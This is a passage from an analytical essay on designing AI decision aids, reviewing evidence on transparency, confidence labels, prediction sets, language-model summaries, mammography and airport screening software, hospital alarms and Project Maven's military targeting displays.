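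Reviews of the wider literature disagree on whether transparency improves performance. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), some of whom helped propose the model, report that performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. A systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes several experiments in which transparency helped people accept right proposals and reject wrong ones, and some in which it made them faster. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi pooled the results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

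These findings are compatible, since a benefit can be real in several experiments but vary too much to be established across all of them. An average also combines very different additions to a display. A bar chart of fuel use and a sentence about fog both count as transparency, but a designer has to choose between individual items like these.

Experts may also need different information from students. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud as they treated difficult simulated cases of sepsis, using eight kinds of AI-derived information, such as a recommended plan or what other doctors had done. The physicians judged the information partly by whether it added to what they already knew. The researchers argue that conventional aids tend to be most accurate on straightforward cases, where experts need the least help.

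### When the workings distract from the error

The clearest warning against showing a model's workings comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). Online participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a real statistical model. Some saw how the model turned each feature, such as the number of bathrooms, into part of the price. Others saw the same features and the model's estimate, but not the calculation.

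People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow those estimates more closely on ordinary apartments. On unusual ones, such as a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the model made large errors, and people who could see how it worked were worse at correcting them.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload keeps people who are busy reading the calculation from noticing that the apartment is odd. This is plausible and resembles attentional tunnelling, but it fits the vehicle experiments badly. If more detail overloaded people, they should have taken longer or reported more workload, and in most of those experiments they did neither. The students with bar charts were faster. Overloaded people do sometimes give up and hurry, as Monfort and colleagues suspected of participants who saw many false icons.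 But the students also became better at telling right advice from wrong, which they would not have done if they had stopped reading.

A rival explanation is that reasons, good or bad, persuade people that the software is competent, so they accept more of everything it recommends. This fits the students' shift towards agreement, but it fits the apartment experiment less well, because people who saw the workings followed the ordinary estimates no more closely than those who did not.

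People may also check the wrong thing. Someone who can see how much the model adds for each bathroom can check the sum and find it correct, without asking whether three bathrooms make sense in such a small apartment. Someone who sees only the apartment's details and the estimate has no arithmetic to distract them. This would explain why showing the model's workings did harm only when the inputs were strange.

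In the experiment reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants were told before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, greater transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they expected a less reliable aid, but not when they expected a reliable one. People seem to read explanations closely only if they think they might find a mistake. If so, military operators are least likely to examine the explanations given by the software they trust most.

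These accounts lead to different designs. If overload is to blame, a shorter explanation should help. But if people are checking the wrong thing, a short explanation of the model's arithmetic could do as much harm as a long one, and it would be more useful to tell them that the apartment is unlike those the model learned from. The evidence favours this kind of warning, at least for displays meant to catch rare, large errors. An operator who sees "few examples of this vehicle in snow" learns where the software is weak, which a list of matched features does not show.

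### A confidence figure as advice

The 2024 experiment with 131 students also tested confidence ratings, a very short form of explanation. About half the students saw beside each recommendation whether the aid was "highly" confident, which they knew meant 90 percent, or "somewhat" confident, which meant 60 percent.

Students who saw the confidence labels did no better than those who did not, and were no faster or slower overall. They did use the labels, because when the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, and took longer to decide. The researchers had hoped that low confidence would prompt students to study the bar charts and find the aid's mistake, but they found no sign that the charts and labels worked better together.

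Horvitz and Barry's measure of the value of displayed information helps to explain this. When there are two vehicles to choose from, following an aid that is right 60 percent of the time is still better than rejecting its advice. A student who has no time to check should therefore agree with the aid under either label. Since the label doesn't change the decision, its only value is to show where checking is worthwhile.

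A confidence score is more useful when it can reverse the operator's decision. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots used an aid to deal with ice on an aircraft in flight. The aid was right on 89 percent of trials when its confidence was high, but on only 25 percent when its confidence was low. If there were two options and the two confidence levels were equally common, a pilot who always agreed with the aid would be right 57 percent of the time, while one who followed high-confidence advice and did the opposite of low-confidence advice would be right 82 percent of the time. Pilots who saw the confidence display were less likely to follow wrong advice. Some did the opposite whenever confidence was low, so they also rejected low-confidence advice that was right.

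The same test applies to the ship's operator who loses 100 by engaging a harmless aircraft and 60 by sparing a hostile one. The expected losses are equal when the chance that the aircraft is hostile is 62.5 percent. An operator with no time to investigate should engage if the software gives 70 or 90 percent but not if it gives 50, so the difference between two figures is worth reading only when they fall on opposite sides of 62.5 percent. A designer could therefore show confidence only when it is near or below this threshold. The threshold depends on the losses, though, and people disagree about them.

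### Prediction sets

Software can also express doubt by offering several answers. A prediction set contains every answer that the model cannot rule out at a chosen level of coverage, which is the share of cases in which the set includes the right answer. Conformal prediction is a standard way to build such sets. The developer runs the model on examples that it did not learn from and records the score it gave to the correct answer each time. These scores determine a cut-off $q$. For a new image $x$, the display lists every answer $y$ whose score is at least as high:

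$$C(x) = \{\, y : p(y \mid x) \ge q \,\}$$

Suppose a developer has 19 test images, and the four lowest scores the model gave to a correct answer are 0.04, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.30. The method sets the cut-off at the fourth lowest score for 80 percent coverage, the second lowest for 90 percent and the lowest for 95 percent. The model then scores a new image 0.62 for a tank, 0.21 for an armoured carrier, 0.09 for a truck, 0.05 for a bus and 0.03 for a tractor.

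| Coverage | Cut-off | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.30 | Tank |
| 90% | 0.08 | Tank, armoured carrier, truck |
| 95% | 0.04 | Tank, armoured carrier, truck, bus |

The operator gets one answer at 80 percent and four at 95 percent. With only 19 test images, the method could not guarantee 99 percent without listing every category the model knows. The longer lists are safer in that they include the bus, but they leave the operator to decide whether the object is a tank or a bus, which is the decision the software was meant to help with.

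The guarantee holds on average over many images, so it can fail much more often on one type of vehicle than on another. It also holds only if new images resemble the test images. An enemy that paints its vehicles differently or hides them under nets breaks that condition, but the display will still show 95 percent.

Experiments with people suggest that varying the length of the list is useful. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial in which people classified items with help from a model. Participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. The length of a conformal set indicates how uncertain the model is about each case, whereas a fixed list of three is the same length however uncertain the model is.

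In a large online experiment, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found a narrower benefit from prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels. On easy images, people who saw these sets were no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate, than people who saw only the model's best guess or a list of fixed length. The sets helped somewhat on images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were small. Long sets seem to help least, although they appear when the model is least sure and the operator most needs help.

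Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, asked whether people should be free to choose an answer outside the set offered by the software. In their study of 2,751 people, participants did better when they had to choose from the set. Evidently people who were free to overrule the software often did so wrongly. A military designer could hardly adopt this rule for targets, because it would prevent an operator from identifying a vehicle as an ambulance if the software had left "ambulance" out of the set.

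These papers' main results concern accuracy, and long lists would probably do worse under a deadline. An operator who needs two seconds to compare each possibility with the image takes two seconds with the 80 percent display and eight with the 95 percent display. One remedy is to group the answers by how the operator should respond to them. If the rules of engagement treat a tank and an armoured carrier alike, "armoured vehicle" can replace both, but the bus needs its own entry.

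### Answers written by language models

Language models can summarize thousands of readings in a paragraph. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. They gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries a year of simulated factory data and three tasks of increasing difficulty. About half the managers used a dashboard of charts and filters. The others questioned a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

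| Task | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 seconds | 118 seconds | 93% | 86% |
| Medium | 209 seconds | 181 seconds | 87% | 83% |
| Hard | 380 seconds | 339 seconds | 47% | 50% |

The chatbot clearly saved time on the easy task, finding the day with the lowest consumption. On the other two tasks, the time differences were small enough to be due to chance. Managers reported less mental workload with the chatbot, but this advantage was less than half as large on the hard task as on the easy one.

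Figliè and colleagues think a chatbot makes it easy to find one fact but hard to compare several, because each answer scrolls away as the next one arrives. A dashboard keeps everything in view. All the managers did the tasks from easiest to hardest, so practice with the dashboard may also explain why it caught up with the chatbot. A better model would presumably make the chatbot more accurate on the hard task, but users would still have to remember one answer while reading another.

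A commander asking which unit has the least fuel is doing something like the easy task, while choosing a route that avoids threats, saves fuel and arrives on time is more like the hard one. The result therefore supports showing a written answer beside the map for simple questions, but not replacing the map.

In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) report that having a summary matters more than its style. They built an assistant on GPT-4o mini that summarised participants' own notes as they compared two options. In each of two studies, 54 people chose with a gist summary (the overall meaning), a verbatim summary (the specific details) or no summary.

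In the main study, people with summaries chose the better option more often, especially when important and unimportant facts arrived in random order. Gist and verbatim summaries were about equally good overall, but gist summaries helped more when the order was random, as it tends to be when reports reach a headquarters. People with gist summaries also felt more confident.

The summaries led people to read more. Participants lost 3 points for each fact they uncovered and could win 50 points by choosing correctly. Quan and Chin estimate that those with summaries uncovered about nine more facts than those without, which used up about 28 points. Accuracy improved by about 18 percentage points, which is worth only 9 points, although participants could also earn small bonuses for spotting the most important facts. Where reading takes time instead of points, an aid that encourages people to keep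 looking could leave them worse off even though it improves their choices.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. People also tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better. A designer who lengthens explanations to help operators check answers may therefore convince them that checking is unnecessary.

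Short answers can easily omit qualifications. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. Most of the models stated the findings more broadly than the originals did, even when asked to be accurate. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing an overly broad claim as summaries written by people.

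In a military display, an AI summary might reduce a report that one source saw two vehicles near a bridge yesterday to "enemy vehicles near the bridge". This keeps the gist but omits the number of sources, the number of vehicles and the age of the sighting, any of which an officer might need to decide whether to strike. Such omissions were less of a risk for Quan and Chin's participants, because the assistant summarised only notes that they had written themselves. An officer who reads a summary of other people's reports has no memory of the originals to compare it with.

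Restoring every qualification does not fully solve the problem either. In the convoy experiment that Bhaskara describes, adding the age of the report cancelled the benefit of giving a reason. Participants seem to have found the age ambiguous, since an hour-old report of fog may or may not still hold. "Fog reported an hour ago, probably cleared" would take a few more words but leave less to interpret, provided the data support "probably".

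### Detail on request

The compromise of showing a short answer with the detail one keystroke away works only if people open the detail when they need it. The vehicle experiments did not test whether people do this, because the reasons stayed on the screen throughout.

The charts did not help students catch more of the aid's mistakes, even when they had 25 seconds to look. With 12 seconds, transparency did not offset the loss of accuracy. If an explanation in plain view gives hurried people so little protection, one that they must choose to open is unlikely to give them more.

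People who are not in a hurry ask for help, but sparingly. Quan and Chin's participants requested between one and two summaries per choice, and more when the facts arrived in random order. Some participants in the preliminary study hardly used the assistant because they trusted their own judgment more.

Making operators ask for advice can even help, because people who must think before they see it are less likely to accept it blindly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that slowed people down, including one that showed the AI's suggestion only on request. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation. They liked the most effective designs least, which makes those designs hard to impose on a crew.

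A sensible operator will open the detail only when the expected benefit outweighs the delay. Suppose that a wrong decision does 100 units of harm, and that reading the detail does 10 units of harm through delay but exposes half of all wrong recommendations. If the software's confidence score is 60 percent, reading prevents 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile. At 90 percent, it prevents only 5, and the operator should act at once.

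That policy is right on average, but the operator who follows it misses every mistake the aid makes with high confidence. Going by the 2024 experiment's figures, where the two confidence levels were equally common, one in five of the aid's wrong recommendations came with high confidence. The share is larger if the software is overconfident. An enemy who wants to deceive the software will aim for these mistakes, since an operator who sees "90 percent" has no reason to look further.

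A designer can make operators more likely to open the detail by including the reason to do so in the short answer. Instead of just offering a button marked "details", the display could read "hostile, 90 percent, one report disagrees". The operator would then know that the detail contains something that might change the decision. This would have helped in the aircraft example, where the software had read the flight plan but not displayed it. Mercado and colleagues' participants would not have benefited, because their agent's errors came from information it had not taken into account, so there was no disagreement to display.

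## Records and trials from hospitals, airports and control rooms

Most of the aids in the experiments were simulated, and people used them briefly with little at stake. Hospitals and airports have run real detection software on real cases for decades. Hospitals also publish how many marks or alarms the software produced, how many were right, and what everybody missed, which armed forces seldom do. Breast cancer screening has the best records, because a cancer that a radiologist overlooks is usually found later and recorded in a cancer registry.

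### Early marks on mammograms

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman with no known cancer. Radiologists find cancer in about five of every thousand women they screen. If an image looks suspicious, they recall the woman for more tests.

In 1998, US regulators approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms for a radiologist to check. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers at prior negative screening mammograms* (2003) reported 340 marks on 120 cases, an average of 2.8 each, and 82 percent of the cases without cancer had at least one. US researchers estimated that a radiologist in ordinary practice met nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a cancer, because so few women have cancer.

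Early studies of software for detecting breast cancer were encouraging. The review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes one in which radiologists rejected 97.4 percent of the software's marks but still found 19.5 percent more cancers with it. The share of women they recalled rose from 6.5 to 7.7 percent.

Such an aid can look better in a test than in use if the test includes an unusually high share of cancers. The 120 cases included 31 cancers that earlier screening had missed, so about a quarter of the women had cancer. Nineteen radiologists read the cases with and without marks. With marks, they flagged 42 percent of the cancers instead of 32 percent, and 24 percent of the healthy women instead of 17 percent. That is about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer flagged. If the same rates held where five women in a thousand have cancer, the marks would cause about 140 extra false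 alarms for each extra cancer flagged.

Records from US clinics soon supported this. Researchers compared results at seven facilities before and after they adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. The share of women recalled rose from 10.1 to 13.2 percent, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found per thousand mammograms hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20. Only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

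*Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011) removed much of that doubt by analysing more than 1.6 million mammograms from 90 facilities. Radiologists using the software were again more likely to recall healthy women and were no better at finding invasive cancer, which has spread into surrounding tissue.

Both analyses mostly covered film. In a third comparison, of about 626,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, the software did no better. Radiologists caught 85.3 percent of cancers with the marks and 87.3 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. This time they did not recall more healthy women when they used the marks, so perhaps they had learned to disregard them.

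More worryingly, on the digital images, 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software caught 83.3 percent of cancers with it and 89.6 percent without it. The evidence is weak, because they may have used the software on harder cases and this was one of several subgroups. But a harmful effect is plausible, because in a separate reading experiment radiologists were less likely to report certain visible growths if the software had left them unmarked. The laboratory studies of cueing raised the same concern about unlabelled targets.

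The older marks were useful in at least one setting. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a British trial in which one radiologist with marks found 198 of 227 cancers and two radiologists without marks found 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9 percent compared with 3.4. This result is hard to reconcile with the US records unless people use marks more carefully in a trial than in routine work, or a second reader adds less than screening programmes assume. By 2012, radiologists used the software on 83 percent of US screening mammograms in a large research database, and it cost the country more than $400 million a year.

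### Fewer marks and better software in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the usual practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software offered marks only at scores of 8 and above. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) explains that this limit was set because more marks might disturb the reading or lead to false alarms. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they read the image before turning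 on the marks.

An interim analysis covered about 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Women | Marks available | Readers | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | No | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | Yes | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Yes | Two | 208 | 14 |

Marks were available for less than a quarter of the examinations, and those examinations contained 238 of the 244 cancers found. This result somewhat overstates the filter's performance. A radiologist who knows that an image has a low score may look at it less carefully, and there was no second reader to catch mistakes, so some cancers in the top row may have been missed.

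Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson (2026) have since reported on interval cancers, the outcome the trial was designed to measure, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table combines these results with those of Hernström and colleagues.

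| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The trial established only that the new arrangement was not worse by more than the trial's margin of 20 percent.

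Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. Most of this increase comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the 76 would probably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have harmed anyone. Sensitivity can therefore rise a good deal with only a small drop in known misses.

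Not every interval cancer was missed at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists who re-examined the earlier images saw no sign of cancer in 19 of 46 cases. The AI had correctly identified 16 of the 46. In 11 others it had marked the wrong place, so a radiologist who checked the mark and found nothing might have been wrongly reassured.

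Too much else changed to conclude that showing fewer marks turned a failed aid into a successful one. The newer detector was far better, having been trained on more than 200,000 examinations. The software also determined how many people read each image. Most of the Swedish radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year, whereas only about half of those at the seven US facilities read more than 2,000. The Swedish programme recalled about 2 percent of women, compared with 10 percent or more in the US. US regulators had already required the older systems to hold back their marks until the end of the reading, so that practice was not new.

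No group in MASAI saw marks on every examination, or scores without marks, so we cannot tell from the trial how much limiting the marks contributed. Hernström and colleagues mention two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI to the reading process raised detection by only 4 or 5 percent. They suggest the difference may lie in the software or in how radiologists worked with it.

The software flagged about the riskiest 1 percent of examinations, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists did not defer to the software and recalled only 39 percent. In the interim analysis, 136 of the 490 flagged women were recalled and had cancer, so more than one flag in four was right. People have time to examine flags like these properly, but they could not have done so with 2,000 false marks for each true one.

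Upgrading the AI model used in MASAI helped most with the cancers that radiologists were already finding. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) compared that version with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45 percent.

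### Explosives, knives and airport screeners

The nearest working counterpart to CDAO's checkpoint scanner is airport software that examines the X-ray image of a cabin bag and marks any area that might be an explosive. At some checkpoints, the screener must then decide from the image whether the alarm is right, while also looking for guns and knives, which the software is not built to find.

*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Huegli, 2021) describes a simulated screening task in which 122 airport screeners worked with software that flagged possible explosives. The software helped little with items that screeners already detected well, but it helped a good deal with harder ones, provided it was good at telling explosives from harmless objects. Screeners followed its alarms less often when a smaller share of them were correct. When the software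 flagged 20 percent of harmless bags and only three alarms in ten were correct, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms.

Precision at a real checkpoint would be far lower than three in ten. If the software caught 90 percent of bombs, a precision of three in ten would mean that about one bag in 12 contained a bomb. If only one bag in a million did, the same software would produce more than 200,000 false alarms for each bomb it caught. Screeners might respond even less to such alarms, unless a rule required them to search every marked bag.

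The software's benefit also depended on the screener's experience. In two other experiments at international airports, experienced screeners were already good at detecting complete bombs, and the software improved only their detection of bare explosives, which are harder to spot because they have no detonator or wiring. Newer screeners benefited much more. Testing only one group would therefore have given a misleading estimate of how much the software helps the other.

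A false label can also make a screener miss an item the software isn't meant to detect. In another simulated task, screeners looking for bombs, guns and knives missed more knives when the software had marked the wrong part of the bag. The screener checks the marked area, finds a harmless object and clears the bag. The researchers recommended either giving screeners clear instructions about such alarms or having the machine send every marked bag to be searched by hand, without leaving the decision to the screener.

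That second remedy is an alternative to showing a label or hiding it. Somebody else acts on the detection, so the screener can attend to the image, but the queue at the search table gets longer. A military version might send doubtful detections to an analyst at a headquarters instead of a vehicle crew, if the link holds and the analyst answers in time.

The National Academies' *Engineering Aviation Security Environments* (2013), a US report on scanners for checked baggage, describes the same problem at the scale of an organisation. False alarms divert staff from other threats and lead them to expect that alarms are false. The scanners then in use looked only for certain explosives, and the National Academies argued that reducing false alarms would allow them to detect more kinds. A high false-alarm rate thus limits what designers can later add to an aid.

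### Alarms at the bedside

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a reading such as heart rate crosses a limit. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted every alarm in five intensive care units over 31 days and found more than 2.5 million. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible, or about one every eight minutes. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89 percent were false.

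An alarm can also be correct but need no action. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) is a study of nurses at a children's hospital. No action was needed for 87 percent of the alarms about a patient's condition in intensive care and 99 percent on an ordinary ward. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard from a patient in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one.

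Nurses may respond more slowly after a run of trivial alarms because of alarm fatigue, in which staff stop reacting because so few alarms matter. They may also be using good judgment, since a nurse who has just checked a child several times has reason to think the next alarm is trivial too. Under either explanation, a real emergency that follows those alarms gets a slower response.

*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014) describes how Boston Medical Center cut its audible heart alarms by 89 percent, from an average of 87,823 a week to 9,967. Staff widened some alarm limits and silenced low-level warnings that nurses seldom acted on. They gave the remaining alarms a higher priority, so that a nurse had to attend to each one. The hospital found no patient harmed by a missed alarm.

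This is good evidence that a great many alarms were useless. It is weaker evidence that the smaller set is safe, because a short trial in one hospital could easily miss a harm that occurs once in several thousand patients.

### Numerical limits in control rooms

Oil refineries, chemical works and power stations are unusual in having numerical limits on alarms. The best-known limits come from EEMUA 191, a guide by a British association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a US standard. The limits in both documents apply to a single operator's position.

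| Situation | Rate | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running, on average | 1 alarm in 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |
| Normal running, on average | 2 alarms in 10 minutes | About the most an operator can manage |
| Any ten-minute period | More than 10 alarms | An alarm flood |

The reasoning behind these figures is that the operator has to notice each alarm, find the cause, act and check that the action worked, which can take several minutes. The exact numbers are based on surveys of plants and professional judgment, and no experiment has shown that operators cope with two alarms in ten minutes but fail at three.

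Average alarm rates can hide short floods of alarms. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. Spread over a whole day, those alarms would average just under two every ten minutes, which is within the limit. The standards therefore treat floods separately.

The limits suit military alerts that demand a response, such as a warning of an incoming missile or a request to approve a drone's new route. They would be far too strict for labels, because a soldier can dismiss most labels at a glance, and a display restricted to one label every ten minutes would be nearly blank.

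The procedure behind the limits is more useful. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm must call for a timely response. For each alarm, engineers write down what the operator should do, how long there is to do it and what happens if it isn't done. If the operator has nothing to do, the reading should not trigger an alarm, though it can stay on the screen. A label saying "comb" would fail this review. A label on a parked civilian bus might fail it too, so military reviewers would also have to ask which decisions a label could change.

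### What carries over to a military display

The most transferable finding is that a detector with respectable accuracy still produces mostly false or useless marks when its target is rare. This happened with mammography software, baggage scanners and heart monitors, as the threshold example would predict, and it will happen with a sensor searching a valley for a few launchers. People's tendency to discount unreliable alarms probably transfers too, since both screeners and nurses show it despite their very different jobs. However, Monfort and colleagues' participants became less suspicious instead, so a designer cannot count on either reaction.

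MASAI's way of sorting cases is harder to transfer because it depends on the low-risk group staying low-risk. An enemy, unlike a tumour, can learn which shapes score below 8 and will put its launchers where the scores have led people to look less carefully. Airport screening is a closer match, since bombers also try to hide what they carry, but a screener knows that any threat is inside the bag. A military designer who copied MASAI would have to accept the extra work of having people closely examine a random sample of low-scoring images.

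The task also stays the same in a hospital, where radiologists have looked for the same disease in the same kind of image for decades. The risk scores were set so that each covered about a tenth of examinations. A reconnaissance crew, by contrast, may look for tanks in the morning and a missing pilot in the afternoon, often in terrain that the software was not trained on. The threshold that suited the first task may be wrong for the second, and nobody will have had time to test it.

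Civilian workers can usually have a doubtful case checked again. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, or one every 72 seconds, which is no slower than many military tasks. But an unsure radiologist can refer the case to a meeting of two colleagues or recall the woman for another look, and an airport screener can have the bag opened. A ship's crew facing a missile has no similar option. The MASAI radiologists' habit of reading the image before the marks may also take too long for a crew with ten seconds, although none of these studies tested that.

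Perhaps the largest difference between these settings and military ones is feedback. MASAI followed nearly 106,000 women for at least two years, and the difference it found, about 82 interval cancers against about 93, could still have been due to chance. It could count those cancers only because Sweden registers them. After a strike, nobody may ever learn whether an unmarked truck was carrying missiles. Airports face a milder form of this problem because real bombs are so rare. They insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener reacts. Armed forces could do the same with recorded or live sensor imagery in exercises, where somebody knows the right answer, as long as the false targets can never reach a crew that is about to fire.

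## Reports from military systems and accident investigations

Armed forces publish few figures comparable to those from hospitals, so outsiders learn about crowded military displays mainly from journalists, test offices and accident investigators. *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, is the fullest public account of AI on military screens. It describes software that at first made analysts' screens harder to use and later became central to how the US military finds targets.

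### Project Maven in the field

The US Defense Department launched Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones filmed more than its analysts could watch. In The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), Manson says that analysts sometimes watched as little as 4 percent of the video. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), she describes five people who watched a screen all day and still missed a lot. The software was supposed to relieve this overload by finding objects for the analysts.

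The special operators in Somalia who first used Project Maven's software found it useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus's (2026) book review, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), says the early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that the software judged each video frame separately, so an object's label disappeared whenever the software failed to detect it and returned when it was detected again. Manson also said the software was "picking up everything".

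Flicker can make even a fairly good detector unbearable. If software detects a truck in 80 percent of frames, in video running at 30 frames a second, and each frame is independent, the label vanishes 0.8 × 0.2 × 30 = 4.8 times a second. If the software instead removes a label only after five misses in a row, the label vanishes about once every two minutes, and it stays for only a sixth of a second after the truck has gone. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so misses would cluster and the improvement would be smaller. False labels would also stay longer. Scoring the detector frame by frame would show no difference between the two displays.

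Project Maven then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work with the team in Somalia and persuade them to try again. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a blob. A blob could cover a weapon on the person's shoulder, as solid marks hid the lids of jars in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

The software began to prove useful during a live raid, when it marked someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

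That error rate does not by itself make the system unusable. Most flags in the Swedish mammography trial were wrong too, and the radiologists, who had time to examine them, did well. A drone team watching a single compound for hours may also have time to dismiss a few wrong detections, but a team following a convoy through a market may not. The share of wrong detections therefore matters less than how many arrive per minute, which the accounts of Somalia do not give.

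### From the video to a shared map

Early users usually added Maven's detections to the software they already used to watch drone video. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the project until late 2021, instead wanted a digital map with white dots that an operator could click for coordinates, elevation and whatever else was known about the object. According to Manson's interview with The Verge, he wanted this partly because users complained that the existing displays were very distracting.

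Cukor first hoped that Google would build the map. After employees protested in 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract. Cukor then turned to Palantir, a data analysis company, whose prototype became the Maven Smart System. By 2026 the system took in about 179 data feeds, including imagery and intercepted signals.

Showing detections on a map instead of the video avoids flickering boxes, but it also removes the image in which an analyst could spot what the software missed. The Maven Smart System now combines labels and a map with recommendations that pair targets with weapons, so a labeling mistake can carry over into a recommendation unnoticed.

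*What Must a Soldier Still Know?* (Reid, 2026) describes how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps uses the system to process imagery in bulk, identify and rank threats, and pass validated targets to the people who direct artillery and other weapons. Reid considers this an operational advantage but wants soldiers to be able to fight when the software is wrong or unavailable.

The corps used it heavily after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. At first the algorithms, trained on desert images, could not recognise tanks in snow. The team retrained them on new satellite images, and by May the corps was frequently passing "points of interest" to Ukraine, with a record of 267 in one day. This use is good evidence that people found the system useful, but weaker evidence that it was accurate, because the count includes all the points passed on, not just the correct ones.

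*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven reached Ukraine, its raw output still contained ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre assessed. At that rate, an area 10 kilometres by 10 would produce 1,000 false detections, and an analyst who dismissed each one in two seconds would need 33 minutes. Analysts or other software presumably removed most of them before anyone sent a point to Ukraine, and this filtering may have contributed as much to the system's usefulness as better detection did.

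The same review reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. The appearance of the boxes would not have shown operators this drop.

Maven's supporters also cite a more favorable case, in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd who walked into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. A 40-second delay could easily lead to a death. But software that labels every rock and tree will also label a shepherd quickly, so the comparison needs to include how many other things Maven marked in that second and how long an analyst would have taken to pick him out from among them.

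### "Accept. Accept. Accept."

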